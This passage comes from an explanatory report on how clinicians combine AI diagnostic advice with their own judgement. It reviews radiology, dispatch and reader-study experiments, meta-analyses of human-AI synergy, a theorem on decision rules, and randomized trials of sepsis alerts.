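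A > (P + H) × (2λ − 1)

A weak AI with a high overlap therefore makes the clinician worse. There is also a limit above which the clinician with AI can never do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone:

λ = ½ + H ÷ [2(P + H)]

If P and H are both 1, that limit is 75%. The next table shows who makes the smallest errors at three levels of overlap, as the AI's precision increases. A precision of 1 means the AI is as well informed as the clinician.

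| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

None of this would happen to a clinician who combined the evidence correctly. They could always use whatever was new in the advice and would never be worse off for seeing it.

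If a model improves by drawing more clues from the same data, the share of clues that the clinician already knows stays about the same. New kinds of data can reduce this overlap, as hospital records did for the Norwegian stroke model.

The exact thresholds should not be applied to real clinics because the theory assumes that clinicians give the AI's advice full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. λ has yet to be measured in practice. The theory is still useful for its general prediction that an accurate model can make clinicians worse if they already know most of the information it provides.

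### Agreement in everyday practice

The radiologists in the experiment knew their answers would not affect any patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in an American health system that introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

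On average, radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but much of the gap in agreement arises because clots are uncommon. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans, and a radiologist who diagnosed them in a random 10% would agree with 90% of the AI's negative results and only 10% of its positive ones. As a share of all scans, disagreements in each direction were about equally common, with the AI alone finding a clot in 1.74% and the radiologist alone finding one in 1.57%.

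Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised.

#### Why agreement is not accuracy

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned the flags were usually right, or equally that they stopped checking them, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may have feared blame for missing a clot that the AI had flagged. Accepting a false flag raises agreement but lowers accuracy, and the study could not measure accuracy because it had no independent record of which patients had a clot.

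Agreement also does not show that the AI influenced anyone. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before 99.7% of alerts arrived, and would have found many of the clots without the AI. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot rose only slightly, from 10.1% before the AI to 10.3% afterwards.

The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. The one-year rate was stable at just under 12%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. The AI did not necessarily cause this rise, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients.

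#### Differences between radiologists

By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive flags, while one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is probably noise, because radiologists who read few scans saw only a few flags. Women rejected 12% of positive flags and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Agreement with the AI was highest among radiologists who inspected its evidence moderately often. Those who opened the preview image for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of positive flags. Acceptance was 81% both among those who rarely opened it (8% of alerts) and among those who opened it most often (45%). The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked bypassed the AI, while those who looked most often examined it critically. If so, ignoring advice and checking it carefully can lead to the same rejection rate.

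#### What repeat scans showed

About 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, which offers a partial check on the disagreements. When the radiologist had rejected a positive flag, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the repeat scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. These percentages appear to be based on only 26 patients.

When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan that the AI did not flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. In another 31%, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot and the AI again did not flag one. The 54% may not all be mistakes by the radiologist. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of cases, perhaps because treatment had cleared it. Doctors also chose which patients to scan again, so these patients may not be typical.

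### Wrong advice and the effect of explanations

To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to know when the advice is wrong, which they can ensure by supplying wrong advice on purpose. An experiment with only correct advice can show whether clinicians reject correct advice, but not whether they would accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation, which its authors acknowledge. Clinicians in its experiment would have done well by agreeing with all the advice.

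Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to let clinicians check the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors in internal and emergency medicine benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation. But an explanation that makes all advice more persuasive would also lead clinicians to accept more wrong advice.

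*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test whether an AI's explanation persuades clinicians regardless of the information it contains. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then reconsidered it after seeing the AI's dose, and again after seeing an explanation. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled the explanation so that it gave the wrong importance to each patient feature. If a nonsensical explanation reassures clinicians as much as a genuine one, they are not using explanations to check the advice.

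Other experiments found that explanations added little to the effect of the advice itself. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Seeing an AI's suggestion significantly changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions, so clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

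*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Explanations do not appear to reduce overreliance on AI advice in the studies that Amin and colleagues review, and may have increased it in some. One reason may be that many explanations show which data influenced a prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. A heat map can draw attention to a shadow on a lung scan, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a clot.

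Using an AI can also make clinicians more cautious about it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated gestational age from scans with a model's help. Their average rating of how comfortable they would be using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Whether this caution improved their calibration depends on which advice they then rejected.

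### Can clinicians learn when to trust a model?

#### Feedback on outcomes

People can learn how reliable advice is only if they find out what happened. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, whose centre had no system for telling them how their cases ended. One said it was "very rare that I get to know what the patient's problem actually was." The centre used to review some of each dispatcher's calls every year, but had recently stopped because of the workload. The study covers only one centre, but the problem doesn't seem specific to Oslo.

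Dispatchers in such a place would find it hard to learn how much to trust an AI alert. They might never find out that they had dismissed a correct alert, but they might hear from the ambulance crew after following a false one, so they would learn to trust the alerts too little.

Individual dispatchers would learn slowly even with complete feedback. In Copenhagen, about 3.4% of the alerts that contradicted dispatchers were correct. At that rate, a dispatcher who learned the outcomes of 20 such alerts would have a 50% chance of seeing none that were correct. Results pooled across the centre would be more informative than any one dispatcher's experience.

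Feedback about clinicians' own accuracy may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. To know when to defer, clinicians need to judge their own accuracy as well as the model's.

Feedback will not help much if clinicians follow advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Many of the Oslo dispatchers followed their written protocol exactly, even when they thought no ambulance was needed, partly because doing so protected them from complaints. If managers judged dispatchers by whether they followed AI alerts, compliance could rise regardless of how often the alerts were wrong.

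#### Practice with the model's errors

Before the radiology experiment, participants read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They still gave its advice too little weight and double-counted evidence they shared with it, so general familiarity with a model is evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

Practice might be more useful if it focused on cases where the clinician and the model disagree, and revealed the correct answer after each one. Clinicians could then learn which kinds of patient the model gets wrong and whether they tend to get the same ones wrong themselves. For example, a dispatcher might learn that the software also makes errors when patients are gasping, so when a caller describes strange breathing, the lack of an alert is little reassurance. The errors described above suggest this approach, but it still needs to be tested in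 a trial.

#### Displaying confidence

A model can also display the uncertainty of its predictions. The radiologists saw exact probabilities, yet the AI harmed their judgement in the cases where those probabilities were uncertain. People do not automatically discount a prediction that is shown to be uncertain, as the Swedish ambulance trial also found.

Hiding uncertain predictions might work better than labelling them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, given how radiologists actually behaved. The AI alone would handle many of the cases in which it was confident, radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its prediction, and few cases would go to a radiologist who could see it. Many more cases would benefit from both if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. An emergency service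 that won't let software decide alone could still withhold the AI's least certain predictions.

### Why the effect can change with use

Clinicians may respond differently to a model after a year than in its first week. They may learn its weaknesses, tire of its alerts or stop checking its answers. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon argues that careful checking becomes harder to motivate as AI improves, because people find errors less often. Ten checks will find one error on average if a model is wrong once in 10 cases, but a clinician may check for weeks without finding any if it is wrong once in 200.

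In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) divide these changes into separate effects. The immediate effect is the change in results when clinicians first receive assistance. The habituation effect is the further change after repeated use. The overall effect is the sum of these two. The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who lose the software after using it and clinicians who never had it.

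As an invented example, suppose that clinicians detect 70% of cases without a model, 80% when they first use it and 74% after a year. If the software then fails, they detect 66%. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6, the overall effect is +4 and the skilling effect is −4. A one-week trial would measure the 10-point gain but not the later decline or the lost skill.

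A model can also cause early harm that disappears as clinicians learn to use it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before clinicians use such a model on real cases. When an early benefit fades, they suggest refresher training or offering advice only on the decisions where it is most likely to help. Interviews may be needed to find out whether clinicians have begun to accept or ignore all the advice, because either can erase the benefit.

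Most trials cannot detect changes in behaviour over time. In a review of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In trials that randomize individual decisions, as the Copenhagen trial did, learning can carry over into the control group. Clinicians also see fewer alerts than they would in permanent use, so any fatigue or overreliance may not develop fully during the trial.

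Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing clinicians instead. Some would always have the model, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose access at different times. Comparing clinicians who have just gained access with long-term users would show habituation, and comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it would show changes in skill. But fewer clinicians would contribute to the estimate of the overall effect, so a service with few dispatchers might have to choose between measuring that effect precisely and learning how it changes.

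## Do clinicians with AI outperform the AI alone?

Clinicians with AI usually don't outperform the AI alone if the AI is more accurate than they are. In most experiments, people with AI do better than people without it (augmentation) but worse than the AI alone, so there is no synergy. The result depends on what people do when the AI disagrees with them, and we can calculate how well they must handle those disagreements to beat it.

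### How disagreements determine combined accuracy

Assume that clinicians keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Advice can then change the result only when one of them is right and the other is wrong:

Combined accuracy = clinician's accuracy + (share of cases only the AI gets right × rate of accepting its correction) − (share of cases only the clinician gets right × rate of being misled)

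In an invented example, clinicians are right in 80% of cases and the AI is right in 90%. Both are right in 75% of cases, only the AI in 15%, only the clinician in 5%, and neither in the remaining 5%.

| Corrections accepted | Misled when the AI is wrong | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80 + 7.5 − 1 = 86.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 80 + 12 − 1 = 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 80 + 15 − 5 = 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 80 + 15 − 0 = 95% |

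Augmentation is easy in this example because the AI gives three corrections for every piece of misleading advice. Synergy is much harder because clinicians have to beat the AI, which means rejecting more pieces of misleading advice than corrections. Since corrections are three times as common, even clinicians who are never misled have to accept more than two-thirds of them. If they follow a fifth of the misleading advice, they have to accept more than 73% of the corrections.

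Clinicians can't outperform the AI just by trusting it more. If they accept 70% of its contrary advice, whether right or wrong, they will be correct in 87% of cases, and accepting all of it would only raise this to the AI's own 90%. To exceed 90%, they must accept correct advice more often than wrong advice.

A more accurate AI makes synergy even harder to achieve. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, so that only the AI is right in 18% of cases and only the clinician is right in 3%. If clinicians still accept half of the AI's corrections and are misled in a fifth of the cases where only they are right, their accuracy rises from 86.5% to 88.4%. But their gap with the AI grows from 3.5 to 6.6 percentage points, and they would need to accept about 87% of its corrections to match it.

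The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity if we count only true cases. In the 2014 recordings from Copenhagen, the model detected 117 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers recognised 10 that the model missed. To recognise more arrests than the model, dispatchers with alerts would have had to accept at least 108 of the 117 corrections (92%) without missing any arrest they would have recognised on their own. Dispatchers were already more accurate overall, however. During the trial period, they made roughly 900 errors, counting missed arrests and false identifications, while the model made about 4,500.

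Measured acceptance rates are often far below 73%. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), nobody has yet published the share of a hospital's own cases that only a language model gets right, or the share that only unaided clinicians get right.

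### Experiments from many fields

In the 2024 meta-analysis that defined augmentation and synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the number of standard deviations between two average scores, corrected for small samples.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

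The direction of the second result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

That may be true, but the reversal could also occur if people simply favour their own opinion. Suppose people always accept 40% of corrections and are misled by 10% of wrong advice. In the example above, where the AI is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%, the combination reaches 85.5%, well below the AI. If the two swap places, so that the clinician is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 80%, the same habits give 90.5%, which is better than either alone. The clinicians judge advice equally well in both examples, but favouring their own answers loses less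 accuracy when those answers are usually the better ones.

The pooled averages are a poor estimate for any particular clinic. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and their participants include students and paid online workers as well as doctors. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists deepfake classification, demand forecasting and medical diagnosis among the tasks. Results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

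#### Newer AI systems

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. They covered 420 papers published up to October 2026, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so the pattern has persisted with newer systems.

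The 0.35 is based on much less evidence than the 0.53, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, although a second AI agent audited a sample and largely agreed with the first.

#### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in a typical study saw about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Researchers told participants the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies. Without those answers, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

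| Experimental conditions | Results | Compared with the better of human or AI (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback on outcomes | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen which explanations accompany wrong answers. But both positive estimates are compatible with no synergy, and the last one is based on 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

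Even if feedback produces synergy in the laboratory, emergency services would struggle to provide the same feedback. Participants in these experiments learned the correct answer right after each case, whereas the dispatchers interviewed in Oslo rarely learned it.

### Clinicians who judged the same patients with and without AI

Reader studies, in which clinicians assess past cases, allow a closer comparison for medicine. If the same clinician judges the same case with and without AI, differences between clinicians or patients can't explain the result. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 such judgements, or reads, in six settings.

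They scored each probability by how close it was to the truth:

Score = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

Truth is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. A clinician who gives a 70% probability to a patient with melanoma scores 0.91, and an AI that gives 80% scores 0.96. The last column of the table, calculated from the two columns before it, shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided clinicians disappeared when clinicians had the AI's help.

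| Setting | Reads | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone | Share of AI's lead closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no clinical history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
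| Melanoma, AI prediction | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI prediction and explanation | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. The gains in the two X-ray settings with clinical history were small enough to be due to chance. The shortfall against the AI was statistically clearer, though borderline in the melanoma setting where the AI gave only its prediction.

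These results come from only two studies, so they are not six independent confirmations. The four X-ray settings are all parts of the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Their own analysis included all of the experiment's designs, used a different measure of error, and found no average benefit from AI. The X-ray gains here are so small that the two analyses hardly conflict.

In design 2, radiologists assessed each patient under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. In design 3, the reading with AI always came after the reading without it. A second look could therefore partly explain why the gains were larger in design 3, although Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected accuracy.

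The melanoma results show that assistance can be very valuable without producing synergy. Clinicians closed most of the large gap between them and the AI, and a clinic that can't let software diagnose cancer by itself would be much better off with the AI than without it. *RareLens* (2026), which tested a language model for rare diseases, also found that assisted doctors improved but fell short of the model.

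### Why no simple rule guarantees an improvement

Instead of leaving clinicians to combine their opinion with the AI's, a hospital could use a fixed rule, such as following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that rules of this kind can't guarantee good performance.

The theorem assumes that the clinician and the AI are both calibrated. This means, for example, that among all the patients to whom the AI gives a 40% probability of having the condition, 40% have it, and the same is true for the clinician. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns a yes or a no. The standard it must meet is very low, since it only has to be at least as accurate as the worse of the two in every patient population. The only rules that meet this standard always follow the clinician or always follow the AI, except possibly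 when the other is completely certain.

A small invented population, built with the method in their proof, shows how following the more confident side can fail.

| Patients | Have the condition? | Clinician's probability | AI's probability | Answer from the more confident side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 90% | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | Yes (right) |
| 27 | Yes | 100% | 90% | Yes (right) |
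| 3 | No | 90% | 40% | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | Yes (right) |
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% | Yes (right) |

The clinician and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The clinician gives a 40% probability to five patients, of whom two have the condition, and a 90% probability to 30 patients, of whom 27 do. The same is true of the AI. If each answers yes when its probability is above 50%, each classifies 59 of the 64 patients correctly. The rule classifies only 58 correctly.

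The rule fails on the six patients who get 90% from one side and 40% from the other. None of them has the condition, even though a probability of 90% is correct on average. Sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts have the same weakness, since an alert's average PPV can be much higher than its PPV in cases where the clinician disagrees.

In the general proof, any rule that doesn't always follow the clinician must overrule the clinician for some pair of probabilities. We can then construct a population in which that pair occurs only when overruling is a mistake, so the rule does worse than the clinician and no better than the AI. If the rule doesn't always follow the AI either, we can construct a second population in which it does worse than the AI and no better than the clinician. In a mixture of the two populations, the rule does worse than both.

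This result covers the worst case, so it does not mean that combining opinions usually fails. It also applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. Measured by squared error, the average of the two probabilities is never less accurate than the worse of the two.

Data on past disagreements can solve this problem. In the 64-patient example, someone who knew the history could add a rule to answer no when the probabilities are 40% and 90%, and would then be right about every patient. Peng and colleagues argue that successful combinations generally depend on either learning from past disagreements in this way or independent errors. Assuming that the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent when both use the same X-ray or phone call would be correlation neglect.

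It is better still if the AI and the clinician make their errors on different patients. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person can guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own, so that the AI tends to do well where the person does badly. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the model tended to miss the same cardiac arrests as the dispatchers.

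Combining humans and AI seems to work better for diagnosis from written cases. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's result, because people and AI made different kinds of error. The study pooled separate opinions, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice.

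### When clinicians and AI beat both

A clinician who sees the patient as well as the AI's answer is not bound by the theorem, because they can use details of the case to decide whom to believe. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what such decisions must achieve. If clinicians never change an answer that the AI shares, synergy requires two conditions:

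- Human correction: when the final decision follows the clinician against the AI, the clinician is right more than half the time.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the clinician, the AI is right more than half the time.

Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient. They follow from the accuracy formula, since the clinician's advantage over the AI equals the share of cases in which they catch an AI error minus the share in which they reject an AI correction. In the earlier example, clinicians who accept half of the corrections catch AI errors in 4% of cases but reject corrections in 7.5%, so they don't meet the first condition. If they accept 80%, they reject corrections in 3% of cases and meet it.

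Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical tasks. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. "Corrections accepted" covers cases in which only the AI was right at first, and "misled" covers cases in which only the clinician was right at first.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Corrections accepted | Misled |
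|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

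Augmentation occurred in all seven tasks, but synergy occurred only in the last three, where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same reversal.

Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians in the four tasks without synergy did worse than the AI because they rejected most of its corrections. On knee MRI, for example, they caught 202 of the AI's errors but rejected 238 of its 284 corrections. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. But in these four tasks, clinicians who had been right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI at least 84% of the time, and they were misled less often than in two of the three tasks with synergy. Encouraging these clinicians to be more sceptical would probably have made the results worse, unless it also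 helped them recognise good advice.

The AI's answers may explain only part of the gain for ulcerative colitis. Clinicians made 70 more correct decisions after seeing the AI's answer, but 37 of those came from cases in which they had initially agreed with the AI. The AI can't have corrected a mistake it also made, so this part of the gain may have come from a second look at the video.

In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians with AI did far better than either alone, even though they broke the assumption about shared answers. When the AI shared their initial answer, they abandoned 16 correct answers and fixed 10 errors, a net loss of six correct decisions, but they gained 33 from cases where they and the AI disagreed. This was the smallest study, with 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists.

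The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven tasks. The other two, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real AI systems, and both produced synergy. These two systems were also less accurate than the clinicians using them, so we can't conclude that real AI systems lead to better teamwork.

### Do these comparisons underrate clinicians?

A supporter of clinical oversight could accept all of these results and still object to replacing the clinician. Clinicians in reader studies often lack information they would normally have, and average accuracy gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one.

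#### Missing context

In practice, a radiologist may be able to look at earlier scans or phone the doctor who ordered the new one. Such information could help clinicians be right more often when the AI is wrong. It could also help them tell which advice to reject.

The chest X-ray experiment tests part of this objection, because radiologists read some cases with a clinical history that the AI did not have, including the reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. In Khosravi and Huo's settings, the AI's lead over unaided radiologists was smaller with the history than without it, by 28% in design 2 and 39% in design 3. Its lead over radiologists who used the AI also shrank, by 18% and 36%. These reductions are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, but they are in the direction we would expect if the objection were right.

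Even with the history, radiologists with AI did worse than the AI alone. Fuller context might close the gap, but Khosravi and Huo had only reader studies, not results from AI in routine use. Models can be given context too. The Norwegian stroke model, for instance, could use hospital records that the operators lacked. Missing context is a weaker explanation in Copenhagen, because the phone call was the main source of information for both the dispatchers and the model.

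#### Rare but serious errors

An AI with higher average accuracy can still do more harm. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the AI makes 100 errors, of which 10 are serious, while clinicians with AI make 135, of which two are serious (all invented). If a serious error does ten times as much harm as a minor one, the totals are:

AI alone: 90 + (10 × 10) = 190

Clinicians with AI: 133 + (2 × 10) = 153

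The clinicians make more errors but do less harm, as long as a serious error is at least 5.4 times as bad as a minor one. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point more generally, and consider augmentation an appropriate standard where rare errors are very harmful.

The important question, then, is whether clinicians catch the serious errors, and there is little evidence on this. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that AI assistance led physicians to make very few harmful changes to their plans. It describes one physician who rejected the AI's advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before tests had confirmed the diagnosis. This case shows that a physician can catch such an error, but not how often this happens.

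In the seven clinical tasks, clinicians who were right at first resisted the AI's errors in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the task, but the results don't include a measure of severity. If the most serious errors are also the most obvious, clinicians may catch nearly all of them. But the corrections that clinicians reject can be serious too. For example, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning about a torn ligament adds an error that the AI alone would not have made.

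Khosravi and Huo's scoring only partly addresses the objection. It penalises confident mistakes heavily because it squares the error. An AI that gives a melanoma a 1% probability loses 0.98 points, compared with 0.36 for one that gives it 40%. The AI's higher score therefore already accounts for its most confident mistakes. But the scoring gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an equally confident false alarm, although a missed melanoma can be fatal and a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy.

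## Do sepsis alerts change treatment and survival?

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, develops over hours. No single test confirms it, and its early signs, such as fever and fast breathing, are common in patients who don't have it.

Whether a sepsis alert is correct depends on how researchers define sepsis and when they decide it began. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, found that the studies used many different events to mark the start of sepsis. Clinicians also change their minds. In a Boston trial described below, doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of the patients they had judged likely to have sepsis. Trials can partly avoid this problem by measuring what clinicians did and whether patients survived, since neither measure requires deciding whether the alert was correct.

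Some alerts in these trials come from machine-learning models such as the Epic Sepsis Model. Others follow rules and fire when a patient has a set number of abnormal signs. Many of these rules use the SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, which cover temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. *Management and Outcomes of SIRS-Negative Versus SIRS-Positive Sepsis* (2026) notes that the current definition of sepsis dropped these criteria because they don't distinguish sepsis from a simple infection, though hospitals still widely use them for screening.

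### Alerts that changed little

A teaching hospital in the United States tested a rule-based alert on 1,123 ward patients. The alert required signs of infection, signs of organ trouble and at least three SIRS criteria. For about half of the patients, the software paged a "crisis nurse", an intensive-care nurse who helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. It also paged the doctors if a medical team was treating the patient. The nurse and doctors were supposed to go to the bedside and decide together what to do. For the other patients, the software recorded the alert but paged nobody.

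Clinicians ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of patients with a live alert and 37% of those with a silent one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 7 percentage points worse to 4 points better with live alerts. The researchers had hoped for a 4-point gain, which the trial comes close to ruling out even though the hospital ended it well short of the planned 3,000 patients. Deaths in hospital were also similar (6.2% and 6.8%).

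False alerts can't be the main reason, because a review of patients' charts found that 61% of the alerts were correct, far above the PPV of any of the machine-learned sepsis models described earlier. But the alert was often right about patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. Two-thirds of the patients were already taking broad-spectrum antibiotics when it fired, and its rules used doctors' orders as well as vital signs and laboratory results.

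The researchers also surveyed doctors about 26 cases in which the chart review had confirmed severe sepsis. Doctors had given the recommended volume of intravenous fluid in only two of them. The most common reason for giving less was fear of giving the patient too much. These doctors disagreed with the treatment guideline, and a better detector would not have changed their minds.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a machine-learned alert in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The models used data from a child's arrival and from two hours later to predict septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. In the trial's stepped-wedge design, the departments all started without the alerts and began using them at different, randomly assigned times.

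Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of the alert group and 38.9% of the control group received both an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspicion. The estimated effect was imprecise, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.07 and an interval from 0.61 to 1.88. That interval corresponds to anything from about 28% to 54% of children in the alert group receiving both treatments on time. Staff called the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months later.

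According to the trial's registry entry on trials.co, the designers aimed the models at children whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis, to limit alert fatigue and antibiotic overuse. This probably reduced false alerts, but it also prevented the alerts from finding children whose sepsis nobody had suspected.

Alerts can also fail to teach staff about sepsis. *lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a randomized trial that offered nurses a short lesson through a sepsis alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lesson got only 30 views, and patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

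### Alerts that changed treatment

Leisman, Deng and colleagues, in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, describe a rule-based system at a large Boston hospital that reminded clinicians about unfinished treatment. The hospital had used a pop-up sepsis advisory since 2017, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry. Patients entered the trial only after a clinician acknowledged the advisory and indicated that sepsis was likely. The software then checked for missing steps in the three-hour sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments that includes blood cultures, a lactate measurement and antibiotics. It paged the responsible clinicians if a step was still missing within an hour of its deadline. It sent pages only in alternate weeks, and the other weeks served as the control.

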